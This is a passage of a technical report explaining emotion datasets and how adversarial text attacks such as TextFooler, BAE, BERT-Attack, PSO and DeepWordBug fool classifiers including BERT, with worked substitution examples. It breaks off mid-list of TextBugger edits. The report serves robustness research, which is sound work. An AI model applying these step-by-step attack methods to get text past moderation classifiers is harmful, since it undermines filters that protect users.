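# How easily popular text classifiers are fooled by word- and character-level attacks on emotion datasets, and how to compare them

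## Emotion classifiers, their datasets and the idea of an adversarial example

An emotion classifier is a program that labels a short text, such as a tweet or a forum comment, with the emotion it expresses. Developers use them in chatbots, customer feedback analysis and content moderation. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and changing one word or letter can change their output even when a human reader would find the same emotion in both versions. Researchers study this weakness with automatic attacks, which edit texts that a classifier labels correctly to try to change its output. They often use the share of texts on which an attack succeeds to support claims that one type of classifier is easier to fool than another.

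The yardstick is hard to read without some knowledge of the classifiers, of the data behind them and of what counts as fooling one.

### From words to probabilities

A classifier first converts text into numbers. The oldest method is the bag-of-words model, which represents a text as a long list of counts, one for each word in its vocabulary, and ignores word order. A common refinement, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), gives less weight to words that occur in many texts, so "the" counts for less than "furious". Neural networks instead use word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, often of a few hundred numbers, and give similar vectors to words with similar uses.

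The second step produces one score per emotion. In logistic regression, the simplest classifier in common use, the score for emotion *k* is a weighted sum of the input numbers:

$$z_k = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_k$$

Here **x** is the numerical version of the text, **w**ₖ holds one weight per input number, and *b*ₖ is a constant. A neural network first transforms the word vectors through several layers, but its final layer usually has this form.

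The last step converts scores into probabilities. Where every text has exactly one label, the usual tool is the softmax function, which makes all the probabilities positive and makes them add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a six-class classifier gives the text "im feeling quite sad and sorry for myself" a score of 4 for sadness, 1.5 for fear, 1 for joy, 1 for anger, 0.5 for love and −1 for surprise. Softmax turns these into a probability of about 0.82 for sadness and 0.07 for fear, with the rest spread over the other four. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability.

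When a text can have several labels, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z_k)), turns each emotion's score z_k into a separate probability, and these probabilities need not add up to one. Harutyunyan and Kumar (2026), in *Fine-Grained Emotion Detection on GoEmotions*, build all three of their classifiers this way, with 28 probabilities per comment. A classifier of this kind predicts every label whose probability exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

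Training adjusts the classifier's weights in many small steps so that it gives higher probability to the correct labels of the training texts. Researchers then test the classifier on unaltered texts that were not used in training. The share it labels correctly is its clean accuracy.

### The victims

Papers on attacks call the trained model under attack the victim classifier. The simplest victims are bag-of-words models with logistic regression. Victims also include two older kinds of neural network, convolutional and recurrent. A convolutional network slides a window of a few words along the text and responds to short phrases wherever they occur. A recurrent network processes the words one at a time and updates a running summary. The usual version, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has gates that control how much of the summary each new word overwrites. A BiLSTM runs over the text in both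 directions. Convolutional and recurrent networks often start from fixed embeddings, which give "blue" the same vector in "feeling blue" as in "blue car".

Transformers remove that restriction. In each layer of a transformer, the vector of every word takes in information from all the other words, by a weighting mechanism that researchers call attention. The best-known transformer for classification is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. Its developers first trained it on a large body of ordinary text without any emotion labels. They hid some of the words and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. This stage is pretraining, and a network with this training is a masked language model. (Attackers also use masked language models, to propose replacement words that fit a sentence.)

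Fine-tuning then turns the pretrained network into an emotion classifier by adding a small output layer and continuing training on labelled texts for a few passes through the data. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) added a single layer to BERT and found that it needed at least four passes, but that further passes made it fit the training texts too closely.

BERT also divides text differently from older models. It uses subword tokens, keeping a frequent word as one token but splitting a rare or misspelled word into several. A model with a fixed list of whole words has no entry for a misspelling such as "saad", so it discards the word or treats it as unknown. BERT instead receives a sequence of fragments, which may or may not resemble the original word.

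Comparisons include several models related to BERT. RoBERTa uses BERT's architecture with longer training on more text. DistilBERT has half as many layers and is trained to reproduce the full model's outputs. ALBERT reuses one set of weights in every layer, so it has far fewer weights. XLNet learns in pretraining to predict the words of a text in many different orders, instead of predicting hidden words.

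The name a paper gives a victim model does not always match the model's architecture. *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023) introduces a new attack and tests it on four datasets, each with two victims called "BERT-C" and "TextCNN". "BERT-C" is DistilBERT on the emotion data, a distilled RoBERTa on a news dataset, and BERT itself on a set of film-review sentences. Despite its name, "TextCNN" consists of an embedding layer and an LSTM, so the experiment does not test any convolutional networks.

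People now also use large language models to classify emotions by prompting them, without fine-tuning. The prompt contains the text and an instruction that lists the permitted emotions, and the model replies with a label. *Only ChatGPT gets me* (2025) compares GPT models with other large language models on this task.

### Four emotion datasets

Most attack papers that use emotion data use the Emotion dataset, also known as CARER. It comes from *CARER* (Saravia, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which collected English tweets through 339 hashtags and used the hashtag at the end of each tweet as its label. Tweets ending in #depressed or #grief counted as sadness, and tweets ending in #mad or #pissed counted as anger. The paper then replaced the hashtags with a placeholder so that a classifier could not read the label from them. This kind of labelling, called distant supervision, takes little work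 and brought in more than 660,000 tweets, but nobody read the tweets to check the labels, so no figure for annotator agreement exists.

The public release differs from the dataset in that paper. Saravia and colleagues used eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust). The *Dataset Card for "emotion"*, published by the hosting company Hugging Face, lists six (sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise), including love, which is new. The card's section on the annotation process contains only a tag that marks the labels as machine-generated. The full release contains 416,809 tweets, but attack papers normally use a smaller version of 20,000, with 16,000 for training, 2,000 for validation (choosing settings) and 2,000 for testing.

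These are short, lower-case texts, averaging about 97 characters or 19 words. The classes differ greatly in size. *EmotionClassification*, a copy of the dataset for the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, has 5,362 joyful tweets in its training set and 572 that express surprise, so a classifier that always predicted "joy" would be right about a third of the time. The copy is slightly smaller than the dataset itself, with 1,986 test texts instead of 2,000. Two papers that name the same dataset may therefore have used slightly different test sets, or very different ones if one paper used the original eight labels.

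GoEmotions is the largest of the four datasets labelled by human annotators. Demszky and colleagues drew 58,009 English comments of 3 to 30 tokens from Reddit and had raters choose from 27 emotions plus a neutral category. Three raters judged each comment, and two more joined if no two of the first three agreed on any label. The raters were 82 native English speakers from India, who did not know who wrote a comment or which forum it came from. They could choose several emotions but were told to select only those they were reasonably confident about. Of the comments, 83 per cent had one label, 15 per cent had two and about 2 per cent had more.

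How well the raters agreed depends on the measure. At least two raters shared a label on 94 per cent of the comments, but at least three did so on only 31 per cent. Demszky and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.75 for gratitude, 0.56 for love, 0.30 for joy and 0.10 for grief. They consider the annotations high in quality, mainly because a statistical analysis found that raters reliably distinguished all 27 emotions across the whole dataset. *Emo Pillars* (2025) instead lists the rather low agreement among the dataset's drawbacks. The two assessments are compatible, because labels can carry a clear signal over tens of thousands of comments even if two readers often disagree about the single comment that an attack operates on.

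For training and testing, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one rater had chosen. *Expansion Quantization Network* (2024) lists the resulting split as 43,410 training, 5,426 validation and 5,427 test comments.

Klaus Scherer and Harald Wallbott published ISEAR, the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions, in 1994. According to Demszky and colleagues, some 3,000 people from different cultural backgrounds wrote personal reports of emotional events, which yielded about 8,000 sentences. Each sentence has one of seven labels: anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. The label is the emotion the writer was reporting, so there is no annotator agreement to measure.

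SemEval-2018 Task 1, "Affect in Tweets", was a public competition with several parts. One part contains about 7,000 tweets for which crowd workers judged the intensity of anger, joy, sadness or fear. Demszky and colleagues use this part in their experiments and convert each intensity score into a yes-or-no label with a cut-off at 0.5. In another part, the task is to identify all the emotions a tweet expresses from a list of eleven. A result "on SemEval-2018" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which part it refers to.

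For attacks, whose emotion a label records matters more than the size of the dataset. GoEmotions labels record what readers perceived, while labels in ISEAR, and indirectly in the hashtag-based Emotion dataset, record what the writer felt or claimed to feel. Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021), in *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, examined this difference with Vent, a collection of messages that writers had tagged with their own feelings. Their human participants were worse than a trained model at recovering the writer's tag. Since readers may disagree with a writer's label even before an attack, their disagreement afterwards does not show that the attack changed the text's meaning.

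### How emotion data differ from two-class sentiment

Much of the research on attacks uses sentiment data, where the task is to separate positive from negative reviews. Emotion data have more classes, which changes what an attacker has to do. With two classes, the prediction flips when the probability of the correct label falls below one half. With six, the classifier can still predict the correct label at a probability just above one sixth if the other five share the remainder evenly, or get it wrong when the correct label has 0.45 and another has 0.46. The attack also normally succeeds if the classifier predicts any of the five wrong labels.

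Some of those wrong answers are close in meaning to the right one. Classifiers confuse similar emotions, such as joy and love, grief and sadness, or nervousness and fear, even without an attack. Demszky and colleagues measured the effect of this confusion by merging related labels. They scored classifiers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the assigned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that the classifier found) into a score from 0 to 1. BERT's average F1 was 0.46 on the full set of 28 labels, 0.64 when they merged these into six broad emotions plus neutral, and 0.69 when they merged them into positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. Their BiLSTM scored 0.41, 0.53 and 0.60. The comments were the same each time, so much of the difficulty is in telling related emotions apart. An attack on such data may only need to change the predicted label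 from love to joy, for example, whereas an attack on sentiment data must change it from positive to negative.

When a text can have several labels, the classifier outputs a set of labels. An attack can remove one label, add one or replace them all, so researchers have to decide which of these changes count as success.

Uneven class sizes make results for rare emotions imprecise. In the GoEmotions test set, Harutyunyan and Kumar count 1,787 neutral comments and 504 for admiration, but only 16 for pride, 11 for relief and 6 for grief. One more successful attack on the six grief comments would raise the success rate for that class by about 17 percentage points.

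Emotion labels also depend heavily on single words. Demszky and colleagues measured which words occur unusually often with each emotion and found very strong associations between "thanks" and gratitude, "lol" and amusement, and "love" and love. BERT did best on these three emotions, with F1 scores of 0.86, 0.80 and 0.78. For grief, only "died" and "rip" passed their threshold, both weakly, and BERT's F1 was 0. Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues found that models that only count words came close to neural ones on GoEmotions, perhaps because individual words hold most of the emotional information. If one word supplies most of the evidence for a label, an attacker who alters it needs to change little else. But that change is also the most likely to alter the emotion a human reader sees in the text.

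### Clean scores on GoEmotions

The three comparisons below use GoEmotions. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so grief counts as much as neutral. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all the labels before calculating F1, so frequent labels dominate.

| Source | Model | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demszky and colleagues | BiLSTM | 0.41 | – |
| | BERT | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues | TF-IDF, logistic regression | 0.47 | 0.53 |
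| | Fixed embeddings, BiLSTM | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| | BERT, simple output network | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| | BERT with BiLSTM on top | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Harutyunyan and Kumar | TF-IDF, logistic regression | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| | BiLSTM with attention | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| | BERT | 0.49 | 0.50 |

BERT has the highest macro-F1 in each comparison, but it leads logistic regression by only 0.01 for Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues, whose results varied by up to that much between runs, and by 0.04 for Harutyunyan and Kumar. Logistic regression beats BERT on micro-F1 in Harutyunyan and Kumar's results, which seems to be due more to their training method than to the architectures. They gave rare classes extra weight, and their BERT model then recognised only 26 per cent of the neutral comments, against 76 per cent for logistic regression. Because neutral is by far the largest class, these errors greatly lower BERT's micro-F1.

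The same work also reports a stricter measure, the share of comments for which the classifier predicted exactly the right set of labels. This was about 36 per cent for BERT, 24 per cent for logistic regression and 17 per cent for the BiLSTM. On the six-class Emotion dataset, *Frauds Bargain Attack* reports clean accuracies of 97 per cent for DistilBERT and 93 per cent for the LSTM. An attacker on the Emotion dataset therefore starts with a classifier that is nearly always right, whereas on GoEmotions most predictions are already wrong by the strict measure before any attack.

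### Adversarial examples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, a survey of the field, give the standard formal definition. Let *F* be the classifier and *x* a text that it labels correctly as *y*. An attacker adds a small change ε to produce a new text *x′* such that

$$F(x') = y', \quad y' \neq y, \quad \|\varepsilon\| < \delta$$

where δ is an upper limit on the size of the change. The definition comes from research on images, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small for the eye. Text has no equivalent. The smallest possible edit is one character, which a reader can see, and the number of edits is a poor guide to their effect: "sad" to "unhappy" and "sad" to "happy" are both changes of one word. As Wang and colleagues explain, researchers therefore add further conditions, such as a minimum similarity in meaning between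 the two texts. Any rule that an altered text must satisfy to be allowed is a constraint.

In this report, an adversarial example is a slightly altered text that the victim classifier mislabels although a reader would still give it the original label. A successful attack only has to change the classifier's answer within the attack's own limits, whether or not a reader would keep the original label. Wang and colleagues reproduce an example in which the attacker replaced the word "I" with "Excellent" and a commercial sentiment classifier changed its answer from negative to positive. The attack succeeded, but "Excellent" is a word of praise, so the altered text may not be an adversarial example. Checking that requires asking readers whether they would still call it negative.

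Attacks differ in what the attacker can observe. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how much the output would change if each word's vector changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. These usually include the probabilities, so the attacker can replace a word, check whether the probability of sadness has fallen from 0.82, keep the replacement if it has, and repeat with other words. Some black-box attacks use only the final label, which is harder because a replacement that almost changes the label looks the same as one that has no effect. An attacker who cannot query the victim model can try a transfer attack, which involves building altered texts against a different model and hoping they also fool the victim.

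Wang and colleagues note that white-box attacks generally perform better because the attacker has more information. Black-box attacks are more practical for comparing architectures. They require only the model's output, so a researcher can run the same procedure on a word-counting model, an LSTM and a transformer. An attack that uses gradients with respect to word vectors can't be run on the word-counting model, which has no word vectors.

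Attacks also differ in their aim. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, such as joy for an angry complaint, and tries to raise the probability of that label. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct label and accepts any other label. With two classes, the distinction disappears. With six or 28, an untargeted attack may change sadness to fear or to its opposite, joy, and the usual count of successes treats both changes alike.

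### One evaluation run

A typical evaluation of one victim on the Emotion dataset proceeds as follows.

1. **Train.** The researcher fine-tunes DistilBERT on the 16,000 training texts, or downloads a copy that someone else has fine-tuned, and measures its clean accuracy on the test set.
2. **Select texts.** She draws, say, 1,000 test texts. The victim labels 970 of them correctly. The other 30 are already wrong, so she normally sets them aside.
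3. **Attack.** For each of the 970 texts, the attack program generates altered versions, submits them to the victim and stops when the answer changes, when no permitted change remains or when it has used up its allowance of queries.
4. **Count.** Suppose the answer changes on 776 texts. The attack success rate is 776 out of 970, or 80 per cent. The victim still labels 194 of the original 1,000 correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 19.4 per cent.

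Researchers compare architectures by repeating the run with another victim model. *Frauds Bargain Attack* follows this general pattern with two victim models and nine attack methods, and also measures how much each attack changed the wording, meaning and grammar of the texts.

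## How word-level and character-level attacks work

An attack program has to choose which words to change, what to replace them with, which altered texts to reject and when to give up. Published attacks differ in these choices but share many parts. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents an open-source Python library that builds each attack from four components, and a researcher can replace one and keep the rest.

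### The four components

The goal function determines from the victim's output whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim predicts any wrong label. The goal function gives each failed attempt a score, usually based on how far the probability of the correct label has fallen, and the program uses these scores to compare the attempts.

The transformation generates altered texts, for instance by replacing a word with each of its 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding space in turn, or by deleting a letter. It does not check their quality.

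Constraints limit the changes an attack can make. Some protect certain words in advance. All the attacks in the library leave stop words (very common words such as "the" and "about") untouched, and most never change the same word twice. Other constraints check the altered text. They may limit the share of words changed, require the new word to have the same part of speech, or require a minimum semantic similarity score. To compute that score, a sentence encoder turns each text into a vector. The program then compares the vectors' directions, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. Most of the attacks below use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder for this.

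The search method decides which of the permitted texts to submit to the victim and which to develop further.

In TextAttack, a recipe is a ready-made combination of the four components that imitates a published attack. A recipe's settings do not always match those in the original paper, and some recipes have changed between versions of the library. Two papers that both report results for "TextFooler" may therefore have run somewhat different attacks.

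### A greedy search on one text

Most of these attacks use greedy search with word importance ranking. The attack first estimates how much each word contributes to the classifier's prediction, then replaces words one at a time, starting with the most important. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses the version below in its attack, TextFooler.

In an invented example, the text is "i am feeling hopeful about tomorrow", and the victim gives joy a probability of 0.92. The program deletes one word at a time and runs the victim on the remaining text.

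| Word deleted | Probability of joy | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.92 | – |
| hopeful | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| feeling | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| tomorrow | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The importance score is the fall in the probability of the correct label *y* when word *i* is missing from the text *X*:

$$I_i = F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus i})$$

This formula applies as long as joy remains the most probable label, as it would if deleting "hopeful" left joy at 0.41 and fear, the runner-up, at 0.30. If fear instead rose from 0.03 to 0.45, the label would change, and Jin and colleagues would add fear's gain of 0.42 to the score of 0.51, for a total of 0.93. This addition moves words whose removal changes the label up the ranking.

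The program also deletes "i", "am" and "about", but these are stop words, so it drops them from the ranking. It then tries four substitutes for "hopeful". "Optimistic" leaves joy at 0.90, "upbeat" at 0.88, "promising" at 0.63 and "wishful" at 0.52. None of them changes the label. The program keeps "wishful", which lowered joy the most, and moves on to "feeling". With "sensing", joy is at 0.44 and fear at 0.33. With "perceiving", joy falls to 0.36 and fear rises to 0.39, so the victim predicts "fear" and the attack stops.

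The result is "i am perceiving wishful about tomorrow". The attack took 13 queries: one for the original text, six for the deletions and six for the substitutes. It changed two of six words, a modification rate of 33 per cent. If the classifier had still predicted joy after the change to "perceiving", the program would have kept the substitute for "feeling" that lowered the joy score most and moved on to "tomorrow". If no substitute for "tomorrow" had changed the prediction, the program would have recorded a failure.

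A failure of this kind does not prove that the victim is safe on that text, because greedy search never revises a choice. After choosing "wishful", it will not test "promising" together with "sensing", even if that pair would have changed the label. With 50 substitutes for each of the three words, there are 51³, or 132,651, possible texts, including those that keep some or all of the original words. Greedy search tests at most 150 of them, plus the deletions.

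Greedy search is so common because it needs relatively few queries. On film-review sentences averaging 20 words, about the length of a tweet in the Emotion dataset, Jin and colleagues needed 123 queries per text against a convolutional network, 126 against an LSTM and 166 against BERT. Some of these queries are fixed, because the ranking takes one per word. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) reduced that number by first deleting whole sentences and then testing single words only inside the parts that mattered. Against DistilBERT on long film reviews, one version averaged 362 queries with a 98 per cent success rate, compared with 425 queries and 99 per cent for the ordinary ranking. They found the ordinary ranking better for short texts, where splitting the text can add queries, so emotion researchers have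 less to gain from the new method.

### Synonyms from embeddings and dictionaries

For each word in the ranking, TextFooler takes substitutes from word embeddings. Ordinary embeddings often give antonyms similar vectors, because words such as "hopeful" and "hopeless" occur in the same contexts. TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart.

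1. It collects up to 50 of the nearest words, provided their cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7.
2. It removes those with a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining word into the text and removes those that take the sentence similarity below a threshold.
4. If any surviving word changes the victim's label, it picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the word that lowers the correct label's probability the most.

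TextAttack's recipe differs from the paper on two of these steps, and both changes allow more substitutes. It sets the minimum word similarity at 0.5, because the library's developers found that value in TextFooler's released code, and it lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

The sentence threshold needs more explanation. TextFooler's code works with the angle θ between the two sentence vectors, in radians, and according to comments in the recipe it omits a division by π. The intended rule and the actual rule are:

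$$\text{intended: } 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi} \ge 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{actual: } 1 - \theta \ge 0.5$$

The intended rule would accept any angle up to 90 degrees (a cosine of 0 or higher), so it would reject almost nothing. The actual rule accepts angles only up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees (a cosine of about 0.88 or higher). The recipe keeps this stricter limit by using the correct formula with a threshold of 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.841, so the 0.5 and 0.841 thresholds are equivalent.

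Two smaller settings matter more for emotion data. The recipe compares only a window of 15 words around the change, and it skips the comparison if the text has fewer than 15 words. Tweets in the Emotion dataset average 19 words, so many of them get no sentence check, and the "hopeful" example wouldn't get one either. The recipe also compares each new version with the previous one, not with the original, so small shifts in meaning can add up without any one breaking the limit.

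The other setting is the list of stop words, which are words the attack may not change. It contains "not", "no" and "never", so the attack can't replace a negation, but it also contains "alone" and "empty". In "i feel so alone", the attack may change "feel" and "so" but not "alone", the word that expresses sadness. A victim could look robust on such texts only because the attack can't change their most important word.

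PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, takes its substitutes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. It also uses a different ranking. TextFooler ranks a word by what happens when the word disappears, which is a poor guide if the word has no effective synonym. PWWS therefore tries the synonyms of every word first and records the largest fall in probability that a synonym of word *i* achieves, ΔPᵢ. It also measures the word's saliency Sᵢ, which is the fall in probability when an "unknown word" marker takes its place. The two combine into one score:

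$$H_i = \text{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i$$

In the invented example, let the saliencies equal the importance scores. The softmax over these three words then gives weights of 0.44 for "hopeful", 0.29 for "feeling" and 0.27 for "tomorrow". Suppose the best WordNet synonym for "hopeful" lowers the probability of joy by 0.10, while the best one for "feeling" lowers it by 0.25. Multiplying each weight by its drop gives 0.044 for "hopeful" and 0.071 for "feeling", so PWWS replaces "feeling" first, whereas TextFooler would replace it second. PWWS then works down the list, replacing each word with its best synonym until the label changes.

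PWWS has no sentence check and relies on WordNet for words with the right meaning. The original attack can also swap names of people and places. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes API* notes that the recipe omits this step because it needs the whole dataset and its labels in advance. The omission probably matters little on emotion data, where the label seldom depends on a name.

### Substitutes from a masked language model

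An embedding or a dictionary gives the same substitutes for a word whatever sentence it appears in. For "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor", these may include "broke", which does not fit. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) use this example in *BAE* to argue for taking substitutes from a masked language model instead. BAE (BERT-based adversarial examples) hides the word and takes BERT's 50 most probable guesses for the gap, which might include "terrible".

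BERT's guesses fit the grammar but need not keep the original meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT may well predict "bad" for the gap in "the food was good". To exclude such cases, BAE requires the replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and the new sentence to have a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. Since "good" and "bad" are both adjectives, only the similarity threshold can exclude this replacement.

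BAE can also insert words. The paper defines four versions: replace a word, insert one to its left or right, do either, or replace the word and then insert another beside it. Otherwise, BAE searches the way TextFooler does, ranking words by deletion. TextAttack's recipe includes only the version that replaces words, so the library's "BAE" results don't measure the effect of insertions, which made the attack considerably stronger in the paper's own experiments.

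The threshold of 0.8 differs between the paper, BAE's code and the recipe. The paper gives it as a cosine. BAE's code is based on TextFooler's and also lacks the division by π, so its real limit is an angle of 0.2 radians, or a cosine of about 0.98. The recipe converts this limit to 1 − 0.2/π, about 0.936, but applies that number to the cosine itself, so it is stricter than the paper and more lenient than the code.

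None of the three helps on short texts. Like TextFooler's, the recipe skips the sentence similarity check below 15 words, and one of BAE's developers told the library's team that the original code lowers the threshold so far for short inputs that it accepts almost anything. For "i am feeling ___ about tomorrow", BERT could easily suggest "nervous", which is an adjective, and the sentence is too short for the similarity check. A good classifier would label the new sentence "fear", and the attack would count this as a success even though the label is correct.

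BERT-Attack, also from 2020, is closely related. It ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, which keeps the sentence the same length. When it looks for substitutes, it leaves the original word visible to BERT so that the suggestions stay closer to it. If BERT splits a word into several subword pieces, the attack combines the best suggestions for each piece. This takes a lot of computation. With the paper's 48 suggestions per piece, a three-piece word has 48³, or 110,592, combinations, and a language model has to score them all to find the most plausible.

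TextAttack's older documentation warned that the recipe was extremely slow. In the newer documentation, the default is down to 8 suggestions, which gives 512 combinations for the same word. The current recipe therefore gives the attack a sixth of the options per piece that it had in the paper, which may make a victim model look more robust.

TextAttack's recipe also applies the similarity threshold differently from the original BERT-Attack. One of BERT-Attack's developers told TextAttack's team that they filtered the altered texts after the attack had finished, with thresholds of 0.4 to 0.7 for long film reviews and 0 to 0.2 for a dataset of sentence pairs. The recipe applies the threshold during the search and sets it to a cosine of 0.2 for all datasets, which is low enough to exclude very little. It also limits changes to 40 per cent of the words, or about seven words in a 19-word tweet.

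CLARE (contextualized adversarial example generation), also from 2020, can replace a word, insert a word, or merge two adjacent words into one. In the "hopeful" text, a replacement could give "i am feeling good about tomorrow", an insertion could give "i am feeling less hopeful about tomorrow", and merging "feeling hopeful" could give "i am optimistic about tomorrow". The insertion shows that an edit can remove a text's emotion even when it keeps all the original words.

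CLARE tests all three kinds of edit at every position instead of first ranking words by importance. For each edit, it masks the relevant position and uses a distilled version of RoBERTa to generate suggestions. It then applies the single edit that lowers the correct label's probability the most, and repeats. TextAttack's recipe allows up to 50 suggestions per edit and requires a sentence cosine similarity of at least 0.7, again only for texts of at least 15 words. Testing so many edits takes more queries than an attack that tests one word at a time.

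BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE all build on models closely related to some of the victims, which complicates comparisons between architectures.

### Ranking with gradients

A2T, published in 2021, was a response to the number of queries these attacks need. It is meant for adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack a model as it trains and teach it the correct labels for the altered texts. An attack that needs hundreds of queries per text is too slow for that.

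A2T therefore ranks words by the gradients of the classifier's loss, which rises as the probability of the correct label falls. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for all the words, whereas ranking by deletion would take 19 queries for a 19-word tweet. A2T then replaces words in order of gradient size, using counter-fitted embeddings or, in a variant, a masked language model. TextAttack's A2T recipe checks sentence similarity with Sentence-BERT rather than the encoder most other recipes use.

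A2T takes its substitutes from the same embeddings as TextFooler, but it is a white-box attack because it needs the model's gradients to rank words. A gradient also describes only very small changes to a vector, and swapping one word for another can be a large change, so the ranking is an estimate that may differ from the result of deleting each word.

### Searching with a population

Greedy search makes successive edits to a single text, while the genetic attack, which Alzantot and others published in 2018, develops many altered versions in parallel. Morris and colleagues' recipe for this attack uses a population of 60 texts and runs for at most 20 rounds.

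The first population consists of copies of the original text, each with one word changed. In every round, the program runs the victim model on all the texts and stops if any of them changes the label. Otherwise it picks pairs of parents, favouring the texts that came closest to changing the label, and builds each child by choosing each word at random from one of its two parents. For example, "i am sensing hopeful about tomorrow" and "i am feeling promising about tomorrow" can produce "i am sensing promising about tomorrow", a combination that the greedy search above never reached. The program then replaces one more word in each child.

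Substitutes come from the eight nearest words in the counter-fitted embeddings. A language model selects the four that best fit the context, and the attack can change at most about a fifth of the words. These limits are tighter than TextFooler's, so a lower success rate for the genetic attack does not necessarily mean that its search is worse. The language model also has a large effect on the results. Against an LSTM on long film reviews, the original paper reported a success rate of 97 per cent, while Morris and colleagues obtained 73 per cent with a faster version of the attack. They had expected the rate to fall because the faster version compares each new word with the original word rather than the latest replacement.

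In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) change both the substitutes and the search. They argue that the embeddings and language models used in earlier attacks offer plenty of substitutes but include antonyms and merely related words, while WordNet offers accurate synonyms but too few of them. They instead use HowNet, a database that describes each sense of a word by its sememes, basic units of meaning from a set of about 2,000. One word can replace another if they have the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other.

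The search is particle swarm optimisation, a method that imitates a flock of birds. Each of 60 particles is an altered text, and each remembers the most damaging version it has been through. The program also records the best version that any particle has found. In every round, particles move towards these two records by copying words from them. For word *d* of a particle, a number called the velocity controls how likely the copying is:

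$$v_d \leftarrow \omega v_d + (1-\omega)\left[\,\mathcal{I}(p_d, x_d) + \mathcal{I}(g_d, x_d)\,\right]$$

Here *x*_d is the particle's current word, *p*_d is the word at the same position in the particle's own best version, and *g*_d is the word at that position in the best version overall. The function 𝓘 is 1 if the two words match and −1 if they don't. The probability of copying is the sigmoid of the velocity. For example, if the previous velocity was 0, ω is 0.8 and the current word differs from both *p*_d and *g*_d, the new velocity is 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4, and the probability of copying is about 0.40.

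Over the 20 rounds, ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Particles are more likely to move towards their own best version at first and towards the best one overall later, so the swarm explores widely before it converges. After moving, a particle also receives a random replacement with probability 1 − 2*m*, where *m* is its modification rate. In a six-word text, this probability is one third when two words have been changed and zero when three have, which makes the swarm less likely to rewrite the whole text.

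There is no sentence similarity check. Morris and colleagues also merged HowNet substitutes that the original experiments had kept separate by dataset, and they report that this makes their version slightly more successful. Both population searches are slow. On long film reviews, some runs took more than four days to process 1,000 texts. Tweets take less time because they are far shorter.

### How a swapped letter affects different victims

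Character-level attacks misspell words so that a reader can still recognise them but a classifier often cannot. These attacks do not need a source of synonyms.

For a bag-of-words model, or an LSTM with a fixed list of words, changing "hopeful" to "hpoeful" has roughly the same effect as deleting the word, so the importance score predicts the effect quite well. In the invented example, the model's score for joy would fall to around 0.41. Any misspelling of "hopeful" that doesn't form another word in the model's list has the same effect, so an attacker gains nothing by searching for a particularly good one.

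BERT's tokenizer finds the longest entry in its vocabulary that matches the beginning of a word, cuts it off, and repeats this with the rest. Suppose a small invented vocabulary contains "hopeful", "h", "po", "e" and "ful". The tokenizer keeps "hopeful" whole. Swapping two letters to make "hpoeful" replaces that familiar token with four: "h", "po", "e" and "ful".

During fine-tuning, the victim learned to associate the token "hopeful" with joy, but its input no longer contains that token. The fragments "h" and "po" probably appeared in few training tweets, and "ful" also occurs in broken-up versions of "fearful" and "painful". The other words and the order of the fragments may still indicate joy. Different misspellings produce different fragments, so against BERT it does matter which letters the attack changes. A deletion that leaves "hope" intact, such as "hopefl", may do less damage than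 one that breaks it, such as "hpeful".

### Character-level attacks

DeepWordBug (2018) ranks the words by importance and edits the most important ones by swapping two neighbouring letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. The recipe in Morris and colleagues picks the letter at random, so two runs on the same victim can give slightly different results. It limits the edit distance to 30, where edit distance is the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. This limit rarely matters for tweets. The recipe edits each word at most once, and the largest edit, a swap, counts as two, so the attack would have to swap letters in 15 words to reach 30. A 19-word tweet seldom has that many words that are not stop words.

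TextBugger (2018) mixes the two levels. For each important word it generates five variants, or "bugs", and chooses the most damaging:

- insert a space inside the word ("hope ful");
- delete a letter other than the first or last ("hopful");
- swap two neighbouring letters, again leaving the first and last alone ("hopfeul");
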